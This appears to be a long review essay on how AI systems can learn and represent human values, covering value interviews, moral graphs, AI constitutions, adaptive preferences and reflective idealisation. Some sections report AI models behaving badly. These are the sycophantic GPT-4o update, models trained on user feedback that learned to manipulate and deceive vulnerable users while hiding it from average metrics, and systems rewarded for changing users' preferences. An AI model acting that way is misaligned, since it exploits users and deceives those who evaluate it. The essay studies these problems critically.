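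The borderline cases could draw out distinctions people might not have volunteered. When GPT-4 described stealing bread from a large company that would not notice the loss, one participant replied that stealing to feed a family was probably fine but stealing to get back at the company was not. Rules written without an interview could fail on the first case their writers had not foreseen. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

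In most comparisons, the interviews led to better predictions than instructions people wrote themselves, and usually required no more mental effort. The advantage was statistically reliable for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral questions.

An interview like this might have kept the widower from losing his kitchen. The system already has his three requests and has to select what to ask next. One method is to choose the question with the highest expected information, meaning the one whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about what he wants. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to his accepting or refusing a flat without a kitchen. If he answers reliably, asking him about it provides 1 bit of information. Asking whether he values his independence provides at most 0.29 bits if the system already assigns a 95% probability to his saying yes.

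The system therefore describes a flat on his daughter's street that has everything he asked for but no kitchen, because dinner will be delivered at six. He says no and, when asked why, explains that he makes soup for two old friends on Sundays. He had not mentioned a kitchen because every home he has lived in had one. The borderline case revealed that he wanted one by removing something he had assumed would be there.

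A vague question can yield very little information even when the system is completely unsure of the answer. If the widower misunderstood the kitchen question one time in four, it would yield only 0.19 bits. Bits also don't measure what is at stake. Asking about the colour of his curtains could yield a full bit, while asking about the ten-year lease would yield only 0.47 if the system were already 90% sure he would accept it. A wrong guess about the lease would do far more harm, so a designer should weight each question by the harm a wrong guess would do.

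Later researchers have turned this reasoning into working systems. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a method that chooses questions by how much information they are expected to yield, and tests it on 200 simulated film fans, each defined by a paragraph about their tastes. The method produced better recommendations than a model simply told to ask good questions, and than a method that picked the question with the least predictable answer. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) also uses simulated users with hidden preferences, such as a dietary restriction, to test whether models discover them by asking. These tests are easy to repeat, but they use preferences that someone has already written down, whereas nobody, including the widower himself, had ever put his attachment to his kitchen into words.

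*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes an interview about pictures in which one language model asks the questions and another forms hypotheses about what a person's favourites have in common. As the title indicates, the system did better than people at assessing how well images suit a particular person's taste.

Questions also take up people's time. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models an assistant that asks about some of a user's preferences and guesses the rest, where the user loses something for every question and every wrong guess. Suppose the user loses 1 point for a wrong guess and 0.1 for a question. The assistant should ask about a preference it can guess correctly 80% of the time, because guessing would lose the user 0.2 points on average. If it can guess correctly 95% of the time, it should guess, because the average loss is only 0.05.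 Values that people take for granted are often the easiest to guess, since nearly everyone shares them. An efficient assistant would therefore rarely ask about them, which would serve most people well but fail the few whose values differ.

### An hour of questions that did not help

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested whether interviewing people at length helped a language model predict their choices in moral and personal dilemmas. Each of 46 adults answered ten open questions about their life and character, then three to five follow-ups that the interviewing model based on their answers. The participants also made 25 decisions in short scenarios where values conflicted and no answer was correct.

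OpenAI's GPT-5 then read each transcript and predicted that person's decisions. It scored 40.0%, compared with 39.2% when it had no transcript and guessed what an ordinary person would choose. Predicting that each person would choose the most popular answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. The interview may have helped slightly, but the results rule out a benefit of more than about three percentage points. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than four fixed ones.

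Su and colleagues had another language model audit the transcripts to find out why predictions were wrong. For 85% of the wrong predictions, the auditor found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. In a second audit, done without access to anyone's decisions, it found relevant evidence for about half of the decisions. In those cases, the option favoured by what people had said about themselves matched their actual choice only 35% of the time, while the majority answer matched it 48% of the time.

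The transcripts did contain information about personality. When they included the follow-up questions, one of GPT-5's two best guesses at a participant's Myers-Briggs personality type was correct 54% of the time, compared with 33% without them. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not how a person will settle a particular conflict. For example, a resident may describe herself as loyal and independent, but that is little help in predicting whether she would give up her flat to look after her brother.

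Li and colleagues' interviews did improve on having no information, even for the moral questions. This is probably because they asked about the same kind of decision they later tested, such as stealing bread, while Su and colleagues' interviewer asked about a person's whole life. This suggests that the council should ask about leases and kitchens rather than about what kind of person someone is. Su and colleagues also recommend questions closer to the decision, but their fixed follow-ups, which already covered things like forced compromises and broken rules, did not help either. Su and colleagues' study is small, and language models did the auditing without a human check. They still advise against letting an AI agent make value-laden choices on someone's behalf without checking with that person, even after a long interview.

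### From choices to what people attend to

An interview can also ask what someone cares about in a decision without predicting what they will decide. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute developed a method for this, called moral graph elicitation, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They treat a value as a pattern of attention, meaning the things a person looks for when making a meaningful choice.

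A participant reads a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as whether a parent should be tougher on a disobedient child, and says how the chatbot should reply. The participant then answers a language model's questions about why it should reply that way and what they pay attention to in such situations. One participant might first say that the parent should be firm, then explain after a few questions that he looks for moments when a child can put right something she has done wrong. The model drafts a short card describing this value, and the participant corrects it until it is accurate.

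Participants then compare values written by other people. They read a story about someone who used to attend to one thing and now attends to another, and say whether that person has become wiser. If many think so, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second. An algorithm like the one Google developed to rank web pages then finds the values that the most arrows lead to, directly or through other values.

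Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. They used three questions likely to divide people, about abortion, parenting and a political argument over Donald Trump. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if other participants did not judge their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had specified in the algorithm who counted as an expert.

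The town's council would learn more from this kind of answer than from a vote on whether to keep the parks committee. A member might say that she attends to the moments when a neighbour who rarely speaks changes the plan. The council would then know what to protect, and could do so even if it replaced the committee.

The figures on fairness measure whether people accepted the process. A person may feel well represented by a description that predicts none of her decisions, as Su and colleagues' transcripts suggest. A language model also writes the cards and the stories, and people may approve of them partly because they are well written. The comparisons have a different problem, because two people can value different things without either being wiser. The graph also cannot include a value that no participant attends to, perhaps because everyone still takes it for granted.

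### Preferences, plain text and thick models

Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord later joined a larger group in arguing that institutions need better ways to represent values as well as to ask about them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants meaningful connection. A recommendation system records this wish as engagement, the company as daily active users and the market as quarterly revenue, by which point no trace of the original wish is left.

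They blame part of this loss on bare preferences, which rank options without giving reasons. A ranking that puts career above family looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. A bare ranking also gives a system no guidance about new situations. If a man values his health so that he can be present for his children, a system given only his ranking of exercise above television would have no basis for keeping his evenings free to spend with them.

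They argue that asking more questions does not remove the problem, because there are infinitely many possible comparisons and somebody has to choose which to ask about. To find out whether a woman values integrity, an interviewer might ask her to choose between telling the truth and being kind. But the interviewer must already have an idea of what integrity is to know that this question is relevant.

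Many AI developers now write values down in ordinary language instead. Edelman and colleagues object that anything can be written in plain text, so one document can include slogans, passing fashions and lifelong commitments without showing how they relate. They say that moderation systems have consequently banned members of minorities for reclaiming slurs once used against them, and that developers constantly have to patch vague principles that fail in new settings.

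They propose thick models of value instead, which place some structure on what can count as a value and record the reasons behind it. They compare this to grammar, which limits how people can form a sentence without deciding what they say. The patterns of attention in a moral graph are one example. In another, a user asks an assistant about health, and it infers that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

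The comparison with grammar makes the proposal sound more neutral than it is. Edelman and colleagues want their models to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions, so somebody has to decide whether a man's fifty years of following a losing football team express a value or a taste. If they are classified as a taste, the system may sacrifice his football for something it ranks as more worthwhile. Edelman and colleagues reply in part that designers who work with preferences already make such judgements, for example when they discount choices made under addiction, and that it is better to make them openly.

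Defenders of plain text can also argue that language models already draw on extensive knowledge about why people care about things, so a short written principle may carry more structure than it appears to. No large trial has yet compared the three approaches on the same decisions. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### Constitutions for unstated wants

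Two of the most important examples of values written in plain text are the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. According to the constitution, Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the goal behind it. For example, someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. Claude should also respect standards that users would not think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using.

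Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It considers dependence on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should act differently if they have said they want to improve their own skills.

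In its Model Spec, which it revises regularly, OpenAI similarly says its models should consider the user's intentions, not just the literal wording of a request, and offer relevant information that the user would probably want but did not ask for. The models should not flatter people or steer them toward an agenda. They should also support people's connections with the wider world, even when someone treats the model as a companion.

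These instructions cover many values that no list of ratings would include, but they leave the hardest judgements to the model. For example, the phrase "long-term flourishing" does not specify how firmly a chatbot should encourage a lonely man to ring his sister when he asked only for a crossword clue.

The evidence on whether models follow such documents is incomplete. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios that set one principle against another and compared the responses of twelve leading models. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec much more often in scenarios where they disagreed with one another. The language models that judged compliance also disagreed fairly often about what the document required, which suggests that some of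 the fault lies in the text.

Those results predate Anthropic's 2026 constitution, as do the low scores that Sturgeon and colleagues found for clarifying questions. Both studies also evaluated single responses. A model could follow each document in every conversation and still leave its users worse off after five years, and nobody has measured whether this happens.

### Values inferred from a month of chat

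A chatbot has to know a user's long-term goals to serve them. Users rarely state these goals, but may reveal them over weeks of talking about other things. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with a friendly chatbot called Day for about a month. Day had no instructions to ask about values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages about their work, meals, relationships and hobbies.

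They also completed an established survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which has 57 items on 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for nature. People rate on a six-point scale how well each item describes them. A language model then used each participant's chats to predict their answers to the survey.

The model gave exactly the same rating as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two random ratings would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the chats contained some information about participants' values, though it was limited. Agreement was best for humility and achievement, and poor for wealth, the security of society and protecting one's public image. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, three quarters of the ratings were within a point, but agreement was hardly better than chance once Yun and colleagues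 allowed for how people's ratings were distributed. The model's ratings correctly reflected that participants valued this freedom, but did not distinguish those who valued it more from those who valued it less.

Many of the model's errors occurred when people had not mentioned a value. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never talked about it. The model also gave too much weight to small remarks. It gave another man a low score for valuing wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

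Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from the survey and which from the chats. Fifteen of the 20 thought the survey chart represented them better, and five preferred the one the model had inferred. One of the five realized that she had misread some survey questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she might give stronger answers if she took the survey again. The inferred chart was therefore sometimes a useful check on the survey.

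The model's explanations could also change what people believed about themselves. When the man who had rated national security 5 read the model's claim that he didn't think about it, he began to agree. He may have learned something, or he may have given in to a fluent argument based only on his silence about the subject. If a system can persuade people that its guess was right, their agreement is no longer good evidence that it was. Yun and colleagues recommend showing people the evidence for each inference and reasons to doubt it.

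The researchers recruited a small group of participants through their own networks. A survey score is another self-report, so the study compares two imperfect measures. One clear advantage of the survey is that everyone answers questions about every value on its list, including those nobody would bring up.

### How much of a judgement fits into words

Interviews, value cards and constitutions depend on people being able to say what they care about. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much such statements leave out when people judge writing. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements came from ordinary practice, such as a journal or conference accepting a paper, an editor putting an article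 on the front page, or readers voting for a joke.

Spangher and colleagues compared three ways of predicting which texts people had preferred, on each of 42 tasks. The first used only computer programs, which can check, for example, whether code passes its tests. The second added written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud, and used a language model to score each text on them. For the third, they trained a language model directly on the texts and the judgements, usually with the scores, so it could also learn patterns nobody had described.

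They scored each method by how often it ranked a text people preferred above one they did not, where 0.5 is chance. For votes on short stories on Reddit, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The criteria achieved 0.165 of the trained model's 0.292 improvement over chance, or about 57%. The remaining 43% is the articulability gap, the part of the predictable preference that the criteria missed.

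Every field had gaps, and the largest were in fiction and academic peer review, where they were generally between a third and two fifths of the predictable preference. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, written criteria captured at least 85% overall, although gaps reached 28% on individual coding tasks and 26% on individual mathematics tasks. Surprisingly, the criteria also captured about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on jokes. Computer programs alone captured between 13% and 80%.

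The gap also varied with the kind of judgement, and was smallest when experts picked the best items from a pool and largest when crowds voted. For fiction, it disappeared for lists of the best stories but not for Reddit votes. It also tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision. Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group shares and keeps changing, so its members learn it by taking part.

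#### Other explanations for the gap

Better criteria might have scored higher, so Spangher and colleagues used four automated methods to find as many as they could. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that an unlimited search would reach only 0.668. Better wording added at most 0.05, and better judges added at most 0.031. Combining the criteria in more complicated ways did not help.

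The trained model might also have been using clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when someone posted a story, so they searched for these clues and removed their influence. This lowered the trained model's score on the Reddit stories, but the gap stayed between 34% and 43%. They also checked whether the model had already seen the older texts in its original training, and found that the gap was no larger for those texts than for texts from after that training.

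Two people then read texts that scored highly under the trained model but not under the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or an original idea, but found it hard to specify these qualities further. A council might have the same trouble with "a street where people know each other", which residents would recognize at once but could not turn into a checklist.

#### What the missing part changes

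The gap matters when a system has to choose. Spangher and colleagues took groups of competing texts, such as several answers to the same question, and checked how often each method's top choice was one people had chosen. They call the difference selection regret.

| What people chose | Extra correct choices by the trained model, per 100 groups | How often the trained model was right for each time the written criteria were, when they disagreed |
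|---|---|---|
| Highly cited papers | 17.1 | 4.4 |
| Papers accepted by reviewers | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| Accepted answers to maths questions | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Papers picked for special presentation | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Stories with the most votes | 6.1 | 1.5 |

The trained model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. A small gap did not guarantee small regret. On a mathematics website, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, but the regret was larger. When candidates are close in quality, a little missing information is enough to change which one ranks first.

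Spangher and colleagues also make the bolder claim that emphasizing written criteria loses preferences people have not put into words. To test this, they collected responses to existing prompts from people and three families of language models, then ranked the same pool with both the written criteria and the trained model. The trained model's top-ranked response landed on average around the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked response landed only around the 60th percentile of the trained model's. Among the stories, the criteria favoured rising tension, dialogue and a satisfying payoff, while the trained model favoured rhythm, ambiguity and voice.

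This is weaker evidence than the selection results because no person judged the generated texts. The two models disagree in a lopsided way, and both could be wrong. Some of this lopsidedness is expected, because the trained model could use the written criteria, while the criteria-based model had no access to whatever else the trained model had learned. Spangher and colleagues leave it to future work to train a system to satisfy the criteria and test whether its writing gets worse. If the gap does reflect real preferences, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives a reason to expect worse writing, since a system that optimized the criteria would give up whatever they left out.

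Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but they do not claim to have shown that it is tacit knowledge. The remaining gap is by definition only what one model learned and the criteria missed. No expert wrote criteria for the study, so criteria from an experienced editor might close some of the gap. Some of the records are also poor measures of preference, since citations partly reflect how much attention a paper received.

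All of the data concern texts, so they do not show whether a person would find it easier, or much harder, to explain why she wants a child than why she likes a poem. The trained model's advantage also depended on large numbers of past judgements, and no town has thousands of recorded verdicts on whether a life was meaningful. Even with such records, residents who disagreed with a written rule about the parks committee could point to the sentence they wanted to change, whereas a trained model with eight billion parameters would contain nothing comparable for them to dispute.

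## Whether preferences can represent these values at all

Even if the council could measure every resident's preferences exactly, including those nobody can put into words, it would still have to decide whether satisfying them was the right aim. Residents have no preference between some options. They hold other preferences only because they have got used to having little, or because the system has changed what they want. The council could aim for what residents would want after careful reflection, but that may depend on how they reflect.

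### Choices without a common scale

During the Second World War, a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying home to look after his mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, treats this as a case of incommensurability, in which the student prefers neither option but does not find them equally good.

If the student's two options were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one would make him prefer it. But he would still have no preference if he learned that he could contribute a little more to the fighting than he had thought, so the options are not tied. A minority of philosophers hold that one option is better in such cases and people just don't know which. Wang disagrees, because even if the student could foresee exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare, he would still have to weigh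 two very different kinds of value.

Incommensurability is a problem for any system that learns from choices. Wang gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. A woman who books Lisbon may have preferred it from the start, may have found the two incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have started with no preference and formed one by thinking about what she wanted from the trip. The booking looks the same in all three cases, so the system will record a preference for Lisbon every time.

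If she picked arbitrarily, her choice is no evidence of her taste, and the system has no reason to book Lisbon next year. If she decided by deliberating, a system that booked for her would have taken away her chance to deliberate. Little is at stake in a holiday, but Wang thinks that Sartre's student also remakes himself when he decides by deliberating, which he would not do by tossing a coin. The same may be true of a resident deciding whether to have a child.

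A system that maximizes a weighted sum cannot represent any of this, because it gives each option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Listing every option on the Pareto frontier doesn't help. Wang points out that the list would include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since the cake is better in one respect, even though nobody finds that choice hard.

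Wang suggests giving a system several reward functions with slightly different weights, all acceptable to the person, and treating a choice as hard when the functions rank the options differently. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 5 and 8. With a weight of 0.55 on cost and 0.45 on architecture, Lisbon gets 6.65 and Barcelona 6.35. Reversing the weights swaps the totals, so Barcelona ranks first. If Lisbon becomes a little cheaper and its cost score rises to 8.2, the two functions still rank the cities differently, as they should if the options are incommensurable. If its cost score rises to 9, both functions rank Lisbon first.

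Wang has not tested this idea, and somebody would have to decide which weights are acceptable. The system would also need a way to handle choices it identifies as hard. It could ask the person, but a self-driving car has no time to ask its passenger how to divide a risk between a cyclist and a lorry.

Residents may have no rate at which they would exchange clinics for parks, even though their council has to divide a budget between the two. An economist might object that people trade everything off in practice, and that a council that spends twice as much on clinics as on parks has in effect set a rate. But the spending shows only that the council had to act. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gives sicker patients a fairer chance but adds transport time and risk. The researchers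 identified the policies that were worse than some alternative in every respect, then left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to question whether public policy should aim to satisfy people's wants. Under such a policy, giving the grapes to someone else would not count as a loss to the fox, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster contrasts this with deliberate changes of character, as when a man who can't afford to travel sets out to enjoy the country around his home. The fox never intended to change his mind, and did so only because it spared him frustration.

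The economist Amartya Sen gives a real example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although women there were generally more deprived. Sen thought the widows had come to expect so little that they did not see their condition as bad. A system that maximized reported health would have directed medical care to the widowers.

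More information would not necessarily correct an adaptive preference. A person who learns that a food is poisonous stops wanting it, but a widow who has stopped hoping for better health may have no false belief to correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about people whose wants adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

Sen proposed judging people's situations by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could eat more if she chose. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the idea into a list of ten central capabilities in *Women and Human Development* (2000). They include bodily health, choice in matters of reproduction, forming one's own idea of a good life, and some control over one's political and material surroundings. A council that used her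 list would ask whether residents could raise a child or influence the parks budget, even if none of them complained. Her approach resembles the empowerment measures, except that her list specifies which options matter, so a board of useless switches would not count.

Critics call this approach paternalistic because a philosopher who discounts a woman's contentment as adaptation is overruling her about her own life. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raised this problem for disability in 2009. Many disabled people say that their disability does not make their lives worse, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. If observers can explain away contentment whenever it surprises them, no testimony from a minority will count against their assumptions.

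Nussbaum replies that governments should secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. A woman with the opportunity to work can still stay at home. Sen declined to fix a single list and wanted the public to debate which capabilities to include. These replies weaken the charge but do not remove it, because providing options costs money. Providing a second bedroom for someone who will never want it uses money she might have preferred to spend on something else.

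Adaptation can also be good for people. If a widower learns to enjoy living alone, it would be mistaken and unkind to treat his contentment as suspect. Elster's and Sen's argument is best used as a reason to investigate. When people with few options report that they are satisfied, the council should find out what else they could have had and offer them some of it before concluding that they do not want it.

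### Preferences that the system changes

Residents may also adapt to the system itself, and the system may score higher if they do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. The usual model of a series of decisions has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The paper's model adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

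The same action can therefore be good by one of a person's reward functions and bad by another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no plan is best by all of the person's reward functions, because someone has to decide which function counts before anyone can say what the system should do.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates each exposure at −100, but one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets −100 for the first exposure and +100 for each later one, so it is ahead by the third exposure and has a total of 800 after ten. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize long-run engagement have this kind of objective,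 because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

They compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count.

| Name | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | Ignores all earlier objections, so manipulating Bob pays off after a single step |
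| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the person miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
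| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still allows tricks that work at once |
| Privileged reward | That of one reward function that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | That of every version of the person the system could bring about | Any version can veto a plan, so the system may have to do nothing |

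A system that serves a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing them, but satisfying them can still change them as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he does, he hates the life. An assistant that served Derek's original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it, though by then he would rate every step at −10.

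If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the same objective keeps him that way. Retraining the system later might not help, because Bob would confirm that he wants more of the same.

Carroll and colleagues themselves propose the last definition in the table, ParetoUD. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every reward function the person could come to have rates the plan at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the system looks for one that cannot be made better under any of those reward functions without becoming worse under another. This allows a tutor to change a pupil who would approve both before and after the lessons. But Bob's two reward functions conflict so sharply that only inaction passes.

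The same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. Suppose the system persuades the lonely widower to join a choir. He hates the first rehearsal as much as Bob hates his first conspiracy theory, then comes to love singing. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story can reverse people's judgement of an example even when the mathematics stays the same, so the formal model alone may not be enough to determine which objective is right. They suspect that no single definition of the best action will work everywhere. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

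Changing how far ahead the system plans does not reliably prevent manipulation. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even if the clickbait makes users trust the site less. A longer horizon lets the system account for that loss, but also gives it time to influence users more slowly. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of models that a system maximizing real-time reward will change a person if the changed person would give higher average rewards than the unchanged one and the system's horizon is long enough.

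### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, in that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

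OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training signals, and that this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model did well on the company's standard tests, and early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also reports the company's explanation that immediate thumbs-up ratings had too much influence.

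Carroll and colleagues had described this danger a year earlier. When people rate an answer after reading it, the answer may already have affected them, so training on the ratings resembles maximizing final reward. A model can raise its ratings by being useful, but also by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The GPT-4o episode shows that ratings can reward flattery, but the update was available too briefly to tell whether the model changed what users wanted in any lasting way.

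In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But a system that aims for satisfaction a year from now could also succeed by changing what satisfies people during that year.

Two studies suggest that the problem goes beyond one faulty update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and treated everyone else properly, which would make the behaviour hard to detect in average results. Real users might respond differently from simulated ones.

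After the GPT-4o episode, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who consulted a sycophantic model about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They nevertheless rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people intended shortly afterwards, not whether their relationships suffered. The results suggest that training on approval will produce a model that users prefer even though it makes some of them worse at getting on with others.

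### What people would want on reflection

One response to all these difficulties is to replace people's present preferences with idealized ones, meaning what they would want if they were better informed and had reflected carefully. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

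In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help him should give him box B. Few people would object, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. The proposal to act on what a person would want after learning or reflecting more becomes more controversial as that imagined person differs more from the real one. After a thousand years of reflection, Fred might care about things he would find absurd today.

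The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of indirect normativity, in which designers specify how the AI should find out what is valuable instead of specifying the values themselves. He argues that people today probably hold seriously mistaken moral views, as earlier generations did, and should not fix them permanently in a machine. An indirect method would also not require designers to list every value in advance, but they would still have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, and how.

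In his essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, examines the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value. He finds this view attractive because it allows people to be wrong about what they value without assuming that values exist independently of them. But he objects that a person can be idealized in many ways, and the results may differ. If so, nothing obvious makes one of these idealized selves the authority on what the real person should value.

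For example, suppose Nadia, who is 32, is deciding whether to have a child, and she cares about independence and about looking after someone. A life without children would score 9 for independence and 4 for care, while a life with a child would score 4 for independence and 9 for care. She currently weights independence at 0.6 and care at 0.4.

One reasonable procedure is to give her accurate information about both lives and plenty of time to think, without pressure from relatives. Her weights don't change, so life without children scores 7 and life with a child scores 6. She decides not to have a child.

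Another reasonable procedure is to let her experience both lives before she chooses, perhaps through a realistic simulation. She spends a year without children, then a year with a child. Looking after the child changes what matters to her, and she now gives independence a weight of 0.4 and care a weight of 0.6. Life with a child scores 7 and life without one scores 6, so she decides to have a child.

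Nadia has made no factual mistake in either case. A critic of the second procedure can say that the attachment she formed to the child determined her decision, while a critic of the first can say that nobody understands such attachment without having felt it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that becoming a parent can teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about, which makes it very hard to decide rationally in advance whether to become one.

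Asking Nadia which procedure she trusts may not help. Today she might trust quiet reflection, but after the simulated year she might say she had known too little to judge. Carlsmith suggests that in such cases people may have to decide what to value, because there is no existing answer for reflection to uncover. If he is right, a system that predicted Nadia's answer would be making part of the decision for her.

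A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal can reply that it handles this case well, because the extrapolations disagree and the AI therefore leaves the decision to Nadia. That seems right, but someone still has to decide the size of her flat. The proposal also relies on what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward, so it has the same problem as in Derek's case. Even if the AI correctly worked out what an idealized Nadia would want, pursuing it could turn the real Nadia into someone who wanted something else.

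### The critique of preferentism

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating preferences as the target of AI alignment. They call the dominant approach preferentism, divide it into four claims, and reject or restrict each one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people act for reasons, and they object to the claim that people act roughly as if they were maximizing a utility or reward function. A reward function that adds up the value of separate moments cannot easily represent keeping a promise, because whether an act keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier. They suggest modelling a person as evaluating the options by each relevant value, trying to weigh the results against one another, and then acting, sometimes without managing to rank every option. They also recommend explaining people's mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and attention.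 This might supply the assumptions about human psychology that Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour alone cannot supply.

Preferentists also claim that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The usual argument is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Such a rule would have stopped the town's system from cancelling the good family flats and later approving the damp ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that expected utility theory covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are worth having.

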